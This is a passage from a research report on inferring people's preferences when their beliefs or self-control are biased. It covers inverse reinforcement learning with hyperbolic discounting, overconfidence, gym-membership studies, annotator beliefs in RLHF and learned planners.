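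Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this inferred belief to build an assistant that worked out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. Players landed successfully more often with its help. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7, up from 2.75 without help.

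The assistant clearly helped, but that is weak evidence that the method had found the players' real beliefs. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but has slow reflexes would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real rules but find them too complicated to plan with. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would probably help most beginners whatever they believed.

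The method also assumes that a person's beliefs don't change, although people who keep crashing tend to learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods, including this one, treat the person's policy as fixed. It studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning.

### Comparing outcomes instead of gambles

Another solution is to show people what happens, so they don't have to predict it. If Maya compares a recording in which she falls with one in which she stays put, her answer depends on how bad the fall is, not on how likely she thinks it was.

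Recordings usually stop before everything has played out, however, and people judge them partly by what they expect to happen next. A chess player who sees a clip ending in the capture of a queen will probably like it, because the capture makes a win more likely. An observer who ignored this could conclude that the player wanted queens rather than wins. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore give each clip the score

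score = sum of the rewards during the clip + V(final state)

where V is how well the person thinks things will go from there. They call this the *bootstrapped return*, and they infer the rewards and V together from many comparisons. V can be wrong without affecting the inferred rewards, because it absorbs the person's mistaken beliefs about the future.

Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One understood the grid, while the other wrongly thought that a robot leaving by one edge would reappear at the opposite edge. The second person liked clips in which the robot moved to another corner, because all the corners seemed close to the goal. An observer who assumed that this person's beliefs were accurate could have inferred that those corners were rewarding in themselves. Marklund and Van Roy's method recovered the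 same rewards from both people.

Learning took about 15,000 comparisons to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. It was slower when people's expectations about the future varied more from square to square, and faster when both clips ended on the same square, because V is then the same for both and cancels out.

The result depends on people judging clips in this way. Another common model assumes that they judge each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. Under that model, mistaken beliefs affect the judgement of every step in the clip, and Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the three scoring rules they considered, including their own, reliably recovers the right rewards.

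### What annotators believe about the system they are training

People who compare clips to train an AI system may also have beliefs about how capable it is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two videos of a self-driving car, one in which it takes a short road along a cliff and one in which it takes a longer road inland. An annotator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives less than perfectly, it may learn to take that road and go over the edge.

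The annotator model uses the noisily rational formula with an unusual measure of value. An action's value is how much better or worse it is than what the annotator imagines the trained system would normally do. Standard versions of this measure assume the annotator imagines a perfect system.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the consequences on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The trained agent made a random move some fraction of the time, and the simulated annotator assumed a fraction that could be right or wrong. The average rewards for two of the agents they tested were:

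| Annotator's assumption | Agent that never moves at random | Agent that moves at random half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves at random | 7.92 | −8.45 |
| Moves at random 10% of the time | 3.49 | −10.91 |
| Moves at random 30% of the time | 1.71 | −8.18 |
| Moves at random half the time | 3.47 | −7.36 |

For both of these agents, an annotator with accurate beliefs got the best results. Overconfidence did less harm than underestimating the agent. Treating the clumsy agent as perfect worsened the results by about 1.1, while thinking that the perfect agent made even a few random moves worsened them by more than 4. For an agent that moved at random 10 per cent of the time, an annotator who thought it was perfect did better than one with accurate beliefs.

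Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real annotators' beliefs affect their comparisons by first showing some people a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared 15 pairs of new videos. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious driving more. With 46 people in each group, the difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed reliably from a third group that had not seen either of the first videos, so the experiment shows only that beliefs can have some influence on such comparisons. An observer who overlooked that influence would infer that the people who had seen the crash cared more about safety.

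### Overconfidence about one's own self-control

People can also be overconfident about their own future behavior, because they underestimate their present bias. Most people are probably neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated about this bias. A *partially naive* person has a present bias β but expects it to be β̂, where β̂ lies between β (full sophistication) and 1 (full naivety). For example, if Maya has β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.8, she knows that she will be tempted to skip the gym but underestimates how much.

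A small mistake about one's own β can matter as much as a large one. In the earlier gym example, someone who has bought the membership goes only if β is above about 0.53. If Maya's β is 0.5, she will stay at home. If she expects it to be 0.52, she foresees this and doesn't buy. If she expects it to be 0.54, she thinks she will go, buys the membership and wastes the money, as she would if completely naive. Her behaviour at this gym therefore shows only whether her β̂ is above or below 0.53.

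Whether self-knowledge helps depends on the task. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) analysed people who must do something exactly once. When the cost is immediate, naive people put the task off, and sophisticated people delay less. When the reward is immediate, people tend to act too soon, and sophisticated people act even sooner.

Even a mild present bias can do a naive person great harm when the unpleasant part of a task comes first. Suppose cancelling a gym membership is a nuisance that Maya would pay $30 to avoid, the membership costs $2.50 a day, and her β is 0.9. Cancelling tomorrow seems to cost 0.9 × (30 + 2.50) = $29.25, slightly less than the $30 of cancelling today. If she is naive, she expects to cancel tomorrow, but she makes the same calculation each day and never cancels. If she is sophisticated, she delays by a day at most, because waiting two days would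 seem to cost 0.9 × (30 + 5) = $31.50, which is more than cancelling today.

An observer who assumes that the naive Maya has accurate beliefs cannot explain her behaviour as a series of small delays. She seems to have chosen to pay $2.50 a day forever rather than face a single nuisance, so the observer concludes that she must value the membership, or must hate cancelling far more than she really does.

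### What gym members paid for and what they did

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, found a similar pattern in the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per expected visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100. Eighty per cent of the monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss over a membership was about $600.

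DellaVigna and Malmendier note that an observer who saw only the contracts and assumed accurate beliefs would have wrongly concluded that monthly members went to the gym at least twice a week. An observer who also saw the visits, and still assumed accurate beliefs, would have needed a different explanation, such as that members disliked paying at the door enough to spend about $7 more per visit to avoid it.

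Surveyed gym members predicted that they would go 9.5 times a month, but they actually went 4.17 times. If they had gone as often as they predicted, even the standard monthly fee of $85 would have come to about $9 per visit, so the contract would have been a good deal.

Several other explanations could account for part of the evidence. Sophisticated members might have chosen a flat fee because it makes each later visit free and so easier to face. That would explain the high price per visit, but not the mistaken predictions or why members who quit waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit to cancel. Forgetfulness could explain the late cancellations but not the predictions. Persuasive sales staff could explain most of the behaviour.

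DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, but they can't tell what the members were overconfident about. Some may have overestimated their self-control. Others may have overestimated their free time or underestimated the effort of exercising, which would be more like the planning fallacy. These errors call for different remedies, since a penalty for skipping the gym would help members who lack self-control but only punish those who misjudged their time or effort.

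### Predictions and commitment

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured self-knowledge more directly. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on future dates. They also predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate.

Suppose Maya wants to do 40 tasks next week but, when the time comes, chooses to do 36. She predicts 36 if she is sophisticated and 40 if she is naive, so her prediction shows how much of her present bias she foresees.

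The participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was in the future, which implies a β of about 0.83. They mostly failed to foresee this. In one version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. By that estimate, a person with a β of 0.83 expects a β of about 0.97 or 0.98, and Maya would predict 39 or 40 tasks.

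This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, in which most participants chose commitment when it was free, since a person who expects almost no present bias has little reason to commit. But few of them would pay for it, which is consistent with their recognizing only a small part of their present bias.

Choosing commitment may also be a less reliable sign of self-knowledge than it seems. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members some contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. The same self-control problem could hardly justify both. Acceptance had little to do with how present-biased people were or thought they were, and information that made people more aware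 of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts.

Noise in Maya's choices can produce some of this. If a contract is worth −0.5 to her and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with α = 1, she still accepts it 38 per cent of the time. An observer who offers only contracts to exercise more will count all of these mistakes as self-knowledge. Also offering contracts to exercise less gives the observer a rough idea of how common such mistakes are.

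A person who buys commitment for the right reason may still misjudge herself. Suppose Maya's β is 0.5 and she expects it to be 0.52. She foresees that she would skip the gym, since exercising would seem worth −16 + 30 × 0.52 = −0.4 when the time came. She therefore agrees to pay an immediate penalty of 0.5 if she doesn't go, which she thinks will be just enough to make her go. But when the time comes, exercising is worth −16 + 30 × 0.5 = −1 to her, so she stays home and pays the penalty.

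## Modelling the biases explicitly and inferring them with the preferences

The observers in the last two sections went wrong because they assumed a planner without the person's bias. An obvious fix is to include the bias in the planner and infer its strength together with the preferences. Evans and colleagues did this in 2016 for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs at once, in the paper with the regretful smoker.

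### A planner that keeps count of the delay

Evans and colleagues' planner adds up present and later rewards as usual, but it also keeps a counter, d, of how many steps lie between the moment of choice and the step the person is imagining:

value(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of value(s′, a′, d + 1)

U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s, s′ is the state it leads to, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. When Maya decides what to do now, d is 0. It rises by 1 with each step into the future, so a reward n steps away gets the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kn). She then chooses by the Boltzmann formula with noise parameter α.

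To use the formula, we also need to know what Maya expects her later self to do. If she is naive, she predicts a′ with the counter at d + 1, so she imagines her later self weighing rewards as she does today. If she is sophisticated, she predicts a′ with the counter back at 0, because that step will be the present when she gets there. The two versions are otherwise the same. Both judge the results by today's weights and set d to 0 when they actually choose, so only the sophisticated Maya's predictions come true. The planner has no setting for partial naivety.

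Maya may also be wrong about the world. The planner gives her a probability for each state the world might be in, for example a 90 per cent chance that a noodle shop is open. She averages the value of each action over these probabilities, and updates them by Bayes' rule when she sees something new. This model covers only part of what psychologists mean by overconfidence. Maya's starting beliefs can be too favourable or too certain, but she always learns from evidence correctly and knows what her actions will do in any given state.

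### The donut store on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues tried the planner on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One branch, D1, is slightly closer to the start, and the other, D2, is on the shortest route to the café. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and a separate utility one step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards.

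Some invented numbers show how this works. Let k = 1. A donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while a meal at the café is worth nothing on arrival and 8 one step later. Maya's valuations are then:

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 2 | 0.83 | – |
| Donut at D2 | 3 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Café by the short route | 5 | 1.14 | 2 |
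| Café by a detour that avoids D2 | 7 | 0.89 | – |

The naive Maya sets off for the café by the short route, since that plan has the highest value at the start, 1.14. At the door of D2 the donut is worth 5 and the café 2, so she goes in, although D1 was a closer place to get a donut. The sophisticated Maya foresees that the short route would end at D2, which is worth only 0.50 to her now. She compares the detour with D1 and takes the detour. If the detour were closed, she would go to D1.

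An observer can reverse this reasoning and infer Maya's preferences from her walk. Say the observer knows everything except the café's utility, v, and there is very little noise. If the naive Maya took her walk, v must be between about 5.8 and 20. With a lower v she would have gone straight to D1, and with a higher v she would have resisted the donut at D2. If the sophisticated Maya took hers, v must be between 7.5 and 20. Above 20, she could have walked past D2 without giving in, so she would not have needed a detour. Almost the same preferences therefore explain both walks, even though the naive Maya ate a donut and the sophisticated Maya ate at the café.

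In practice, the observer doesn't know k, the noise, or whether Maya is naive. Evans and colleagues therefore define a possible person by five things: utilities, beliefs, the discount parameter k, the noise parameter α, and a type, which can be consistent, naive or sophisticated. Bayes' rule then gives

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

They gave each component a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the continuous components into a grid of values, and calculated the probability of every combination. Because one of the types doesn't discount at all, the observer can also conclude that a person is consistent. This is an advantage because Halevy found that about 60 per cent of his students were consistent.

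A range of combinations of preferences, biases and beliefs usually fits the choices about equally well. For the detour, a higher utility for the café goes with a higher k, since the more Maya wants to eat there, the stronger the temptation must be to make a detour worthwhile. If the noodle shop is closed and Maya may not know it, she might also have been heading there and settled for the café. This requires a high utility for noodles and a strong belief that the shop is open. If she doesn't believe it is open, how much she likes noodles doesn't affect her route, so the observer learns nothing about it.

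### Two donuts and one café meal

In their main test, Evans and colleagues showed the model three walks by the same person. The walker ate at the donut chain twice and took a long detour to eat at the café once. One of the maps had a closed road. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, although counting meals would suggest a preference for donuts. This probability rose when they lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. It could explain the detour only as noise, which made its predictions of later choices vague.

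The figure of 0.59 is modest, equivalent to odds of about 1.4 to 1, so the model has mostly learned not to rely on the meal count.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them, plus or minus 7 points, thought that the walker preferred the café. That interval includes an even split, and it may be too narrow. They describe it as a 95 per cent interval, but 7 points is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers, and a 95 per cent interval would normally be twice as wide. The experiment therefore can't show that most people would reach the same conclusion as the model. It does show that many people don't simply count meals, since hardly anyone who did would have chosen the café.

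The closeness of 54 and 59 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because 54 per cent is a share of people and 59 per cent is a degree of confidence. If all 50 people had been 59 per cent sure it was the café and had given the likelier answer, all 50 would have said the café.

### What the human judges can confirm

In two other experiments, people explained single walks. In one, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They then saw either the walk that ended at D2 or the detour, and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For the walk to D2, the explanations were temptation, a wish for variety, a preference for donuts, and the café being too far away. People rated temptation highest. For the detour, they rated avoiding temptation highest, ahead of variety, enjoying the walk, and trying the noodle shop.

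These ratings support the idea that people recognise temptation from a route alone. But the judges already had evidence that the walker liked the café, so the experiment tested whether they would infer the bias once they knew the preference.

In the other experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the walk to D2 and 40 for the detour. Some wrote about temptation ("The temptation was too much to fight"), but more wrote about false beliefs, such as not knowing that D1 was open, or about plain preferences, such as liking D2 better. The model also ranked temptation below false beliefs and preferences. Temptation explains the choice only if the café's utility lies in a fairly narrow range, as in the example above, so it has a lower probability under Bayes' rule. The three leading categories were the same for people and the model, but there were only four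 categories, and one was "other".

Agreement with human judges shows that people find the model's explanations natural. This is some evidence in the model's favour, since people have a lot of practice at interpreting each other's everyday choices. But it can't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the walker was just a line on a map and had no preferences. If people are too quick to explain a choice by temptation when donuts are involved, a model with the same tendency will agree with them and make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues name finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority.

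### Biases as changes to one equation

Simulation avoids this problem, because the researcher chooses the true preferences and can check the answer. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of the average of r + γV(s′)

They changed one part of it at a time to produce different biases:

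| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the highest value | Better actions are only more likely | Random error |
| Probabilities of each s′ | Sharpen or flatten them, or tilt them towards good or bad outcomes | Illusion of control, optimism, pessimism |
| Reward r | Shrink large amounts and multiply losses by c | Insensitivity to scale, loss aversion |
| Adding r to later value | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
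| Discount factor γ | Lower it, ignore everything after h steps, or use a hyperbolic formula | Short-sightedness |

In the main simulations, the biased person moved through 20 random decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could carry rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps at a time and applied Bayes' rule exactly.

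Chan and colleagues scored the observer by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. An observer that ignores the person and guesses evenly among 64 possibilities scores ln 64, or about 4.2. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it could score even worse. In the example of Maya's cake and fruit, the observer saw her choose cake seven times in ten days beside the till and gave the truth a probability of about 2 per cent, for a log loss of about 4. Without watching her, it would have stayed at one half and scored 0.69.

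An observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength often inferred preferences much more accurately than one who assumed noisy rationality. The inferences were still better than under noisy rationality when the observer got the type slightly wrong, by assuming a low γ when the person ignored everything more than h steps ahead, or the other way round.

This is encouraging for anyone who can't measure each person's k or β exactly. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the observer already knew roughly what kind it was. With real people, identifying the kind of bias is often the hard part, as it was with the student who missed the deadline.

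### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knows a person's bias can infer preferences better from that person than from a perfectly rational one. For every bias except loss aversion, at least one level of the bias gave better inferences from 30 steps than rational behaviour did, and strong optimism gave the best.

They prove that this can happen even with ordinary noise. Suppose one action is worth θ, which is positive, and the other is worth 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so the observer can't tell whether θ is 1 or 2. A noisily rational person with α = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if θ is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if θ is 2, so the observer can estimate θ from how often they choose the worse action. But the observer needs to know α, because someone with θ = 1 and α = 2 would also take the first action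 88 per cent of the time.

Their driving example shows the same effect with short-sightedness. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane while keeping up a target speed, but two slower cars are already in that lane. The observer tries to infer which of four possible weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake the car in front if it matters enough. The observer can therefore learn about the weight from the driver's route only if the driver is short-sighted.

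| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Guessing evenly among four weights gives a log loss of 1.386, so the observer learned practically nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. We would expect a score of 0.824 if the observer could tell from the route whether the driver had one particular weight, but could not distinguish the other three. A score of 0.69 fits a route from which the observer could narrow the four weights to a pair, but not choose between the two.

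The last column probably overstates how well a real observer would do. It comes from a different inference method, which searches for a single best reward function, and Chan and colleagues started the search at the true rewards to keep it from getting stuck. No real observer could do that. In both columns the observer also knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned. Without that knowledge, the observer couldn't tell whether a driver who swerves off the road is short-sighted, or is far-sighted and doesn't mind driving on grass. A misleading reward function did only limited harm in this task, though. Driving by the rewards inferred from the seven-step driver still earned 86 per cent of the best possible score.

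### A hyperbolic formula that never reverses a choice

The results for hyperbolic discounting in this study need separate treatment. Chan and colleagues replaced r + γV(s′) with

(r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′))

Suppose Maya's only reward is R, n steps away. Each step back in time turns a value V into V/(1 + kV), which adds k to 1/V. After n steps the value is

R / (1 + nkR)

This looks like the hyperbolic formula, but the discount rate is kR instead of k, so a reward ten times larger is discounted at ten times the rate. In the 61-country survey, however, the people who responded to the size of the reward were more patient with larger ones.

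More seriously, this planner can't produce a preference reversal between two such rewards. Take Maya's choice between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 11. On day 10 she compares 10 with 15/(1 + 15k), and waits if k is below 1/30. For each day further back, the planner applies the same increasing function, V/(1 + kV), to the values of both options, so whichever was larger stays larger. Her choice on day 10 is therefore always the one she had planned. The simulations show what happens when an observer misjudges someone's impatience, not when the person changes her mind.

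The formula comes from a 2010 model by Alexander and Brown but omits one of its terms. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, explain that the original model divides V in the denominator by the size of the expected reward to stop larger rewards from losing value faster. With that term, a single reward is worth R/(1 + nk) again. The 10 and the 15 then shrink by different functions, and Maya can change her mind.

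Even the corrected formula didn't describe people very well. Zarr and colleagues asked 25 people, nearly all students, to make hypothetical choices between an immediate sum and $3,000 in three instalments, one or five years apart. Some choices involved single payments instead. Discounting each instalment separately, as Evans and colleagues' planner does, fitted the choices significantly better than the step-by-step formula, but not significantly better than exponential discounting. Exponential discounting was the best of the seven models for 7 of the 25 people, the most of any model.

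The simpler method of applying the factor 1/(1 + k) at every step also fails to produce hyperbolic discounting. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, point out that the result depends on how finely one divides the wait. With k = 1, one wait of ten days gives a weight of 1/11, while ten waits of one day give (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024, because repeating the same factor discounts exponentially. They propose averaging many exponential discounters. If the discount factors γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t is exactly 1/(1 + t).

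### Inferring the discount function when the reward is known

An average of exponential discounters can also describe a single person who is unsure about a risk. Suppose a reward could vanish at any moment, at a constant rate that Maya doesn't know. The longer it lasts, the lower that rate probably is. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use this idea to infer discounting from behaviour in continuous time. In their model, the probability that the reward is still there at time t is

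S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/b)^a

where a and b describe the person's initial uncertainty about the risk. With a = 1 this is the ordinary hyperbolic formula. They need a to be above 1, however, because a steady stream of rewards that never ends would otherwise have infinite value.

In their method, the observer knows the reward and infers a and b, whereas in IRL the observer infers the reward. Reddy and colleagues similarly inferred players' beliefs from games with a known goal. The data are the moments when a person switches from one action to another, say from spending to saving. At those moments, both actions must be equally good. For any a and b, a neural network approximates the value of each action, and the method adjusts a and b until the two values are as close as possible across all the observed switches.

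Schultheis and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks, one about saving money and one about moving along a line towards a small nearby reward or a large distant one. They added random errors to the switching times. In both tasks, the fit was best near the true a and b, and from most other starting values the method moved in the right direction. They did not test it on people, and the simulated decision-makers erred only in their timing.

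This model also describes a different kind of person from the one in most of this report. Schultheis and colleagues' agent measures each reward's risk from a fixed starting date. At time t, a reward due at a later time τ has the weight S(τ)/S(t). When Maya compares two future rewards, S(t) cancels out, so she ranks them the same way whenever she compares them. With a = b = 1, she plans on day 0 to wait for the 15. On day 10, there is an 11 in 12 chance that the reward will last another day, so waiting is worth 13.75 and she still waits. In Halevy's terms, she violates stationarity and time invariance but not time consistency.

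Their simulated agents do change course, spending at first and saving later, or heading for the small reward and then turning towards the large one. Schultheis and colleagues call this preference reversal, but the agents foresee the change, and it goes from impatience to patience as the risk falls. To model someone who plans a run and then stays in bed, an observer would need to weight rewards by their delay from the present, as in Evans and colleagues' planner.

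Researchers can also measure discounting by asking questions, and recent software chooses the questions automatically. Suppose the discount rate k is either 0.02 or 0.1 per day. A payment of $100 in 30 days is worth $62.50 now in the first case and $25 in the second, so we can distinguish the two by asking whether someone would rather have $45 now. We would learn almost nothing by offering $95, which is worth more than the delayed payment in both cases. *Step-DAD* (2025) trains a program to pick a series of 20 questions, each depending on the earlier answers, and then updates the program partway through using the person's own answers. In simulations, this revealed more than a fixed list of questions did. *TestBED* (2026), an open-source toolkit for comparing such methods, includes the same task and infers k together with the amount of noise in a person's choices. Like other surveys on a single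 day, these questions can't show whether someone will abandon a plan.

### Newer models and real players

Most recent work in this line models limits on planning or attention instead of hyperbolic discounting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers one reward function shared by several people and a separate exponential discount factor for each. It shows that, with one common IRL method, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factors will find either no reward function that fits the behaviour or exactly one, up to an added constant, which may be wrong. The gym example had two similar outcomes, one for the naive agent and one for the sophisticated agent.

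In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who plan as if some objects weren't there. A driver who overlooks a patch of ice behaves like someone overconfident about not slipping. The more an object matters for the plan, the more likely the driver is to notice it, but each driver also has a bias for or against noticing each kind of object. The observer knows the rewards and infers these biases.

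In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, the observer estimated a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. The penalty was 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Because the penalty for hitting a parked car is so high, drivers nearly always notice parked cars whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about it. An observer may therefore have the least evidence about biases in high-stakes situations, where a mistake about them would do the most harm. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to real road layouts, but with simulated drivers.

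*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people playing two games. In one, 52 people crossed a busy road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. The model has a single reward function and several planners with different planning horizons, which it mixes according to the situation. On held-out rounds, the model's most likely action matched what people did 65 per cent of the time in the crossing game and 72 per cent in the driving game, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard IRL method.

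Although prediction improved, the inferred preferences changed little. The rewards inferred by the two methods correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game. When Kim and colleagues ran the same method twice from different random starting points, the correlations were only slightly higher in the crossing game, at 0.80 to 0.85, and about the same in the driving game. Copying people's actions without inferring any rewards predicted better than either method, at 69 and 79 per cent. The results are therefore good evidence that people's foresight varies with the situation, but they don't show that the new model infers the players' preferences more accurately.

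Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires. People whose planning distance varied less tended to be more anxious, but the correlation (−0.30) was no longer statistically significant after controlling for how well they had played. In the driving game, more impulsive people changed their planning distance more when close to another car. That measure of change was unreliable, because estimates from repeated training runs on the same data were only weakly consistent. Kim and colleagues propose a more direct test, which would put the same people under time pressure. If the model is right, their inferred foresight should shrink while their inferred rewards stay the same.

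## Learning or approximating the bias instead of specifying it

A planner like the one from Evans and colleagues can only detect the biases built into it. A person may have others that nobody has thought to model, or several at once. One response is to learn the planner from behaviour with a neural network. A less demanding one is to keep a simple planner that we know to be wrong and adjust it so that its errors do less harm.

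### A neural network as the planner

In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner of simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties, and a step sometimes went sideways. Besides a perfect planner, they simulated five biased ones:

- *Naive*: a hyperbolic discounter who gives in to a smaller reward on the way to a large one.
- *Sophisticated*: a hyperbolic discounter who takes a longer, more dangerous route around the smaller reward.
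- *Myopic*: someone who plans only a few steps ahead and goes straight to whatever reward is close.
- *Overconfident*: someone who underestimates the chance of slipping and walks right past the penalties.
- *Underconfident*: someone with the opposite error, who makes long detours around penalties they would probably never have hit.

Each of the six also had a noisy version, which made twelve simulated people in all.

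The network takes a map of the walls and a reward for every square, and outputs a probability for each move from each square. Its layers pass value from a square to its neighbours, much as a planner works backwards from a goal, but training determines the details. Because the network is differentiable, we can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would change the move probabilities. The same network can therefore learn how a person plans and later help us infer what that person wants.

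Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, so Shah and colleagues needed assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar tasks. That isn't enough, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises the negative of that reward. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

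If some rewards are known, training has two steps:

1. On 7,000 grids with known rewards, adjust the network's weights until it outputs the person's moves.
2. Freeze the weights. On 1,000 new grids, start from a guess at the rewards and adjust the guess until the network outputs the person's moves.

If no rewards are known, a perfect planner serves as the starting point:

1. Simulate a perfect planner on 7,000 grids and train the network to imitate it.
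2. With the weights frozen, make a first estimate of the rewards on the 8,000 grids where the observer has watched the person.
3. Adjust the weights and the rewards together, so that the network can drift away from perfect planning where the person's behaviour calls for it.

### What learning gained and what it cost

For comparison, Shah and colleagues also inferred rewards with networks that had learned to imitate a perfect or a noisily rational planner and never adapted to the person. Finally, they replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed nearly perfect planning. The scores show how much true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over the simulated people, they were:

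| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned planner, person close to optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network imitating a perfect planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network imitating a noisily rational planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Exact calculation, perfect planning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Networks that learned the planner outscored those that assumed one by at least about 7 to 10 points. But when the person was a perfect planner, the exact calculation scored 98.1, while the learned planner scored 86.9 with known rewards and between 86 and 89 without them, depending on the training schedule. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance far more than learning the bias improved it.

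This is true only for the people without noise. Learning their biases gained nothing on average over a network that assumed perfect planning, and the exact calculation scored 9 points higher than either, despite making the same wrong assumption. For the people with noise, the exact calculation scored half as much as the learned planner. Real people make random errors, so the scores with noise are probably more relevant. The fairest test of the learned planner would have been against an exact calculation that allowed for noise, but the comparison didn't include one.

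The results also differed between the two biases, which the averages don't show. For noisy hyperbolic discounters, the planner that was learned from known rewards scored almost 99, while the network that assumed noisy rationality scored about 76. For noisy overconfident people, the learned planner scored 79, worse than the 84 from assuming noisy rationality.

When no rewards were known, the method needed its initial training on a perfect planner. Without that training, it recovered only 2.6 per cent of the available reward. Yet this version best predicted what a perfect planner would do after the walls had moved, getting 72 per cent of moves right. The exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward but predicted only 26 per cent of moves. Predicting the right move is hard because many squares have several equally good ones. Still, choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy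 would have meant picking the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

Later work has removed most of the loss, but only where some rewards are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network on pairs of behaviour and reward to infer a person's rewards directly from their moves. On the same kind of grids, with 5,000 tasks for training and 2,000 for checking progress, the network came close to the maximum score for all twelve simulated people and matched or beat the learned planner on each. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the learned planner did worse because it had to approximate the person first and then solve a second problem through that approximation.

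The method can correct for very strange behaviour as long as the behaviour is consistent. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its real goal. After training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled positions each, the method inferred rewards that brought a new arm 93 per cent of the way to the goal on average, compared with 96 per cent for the true rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled positions each, the average fell to 50 per cent.

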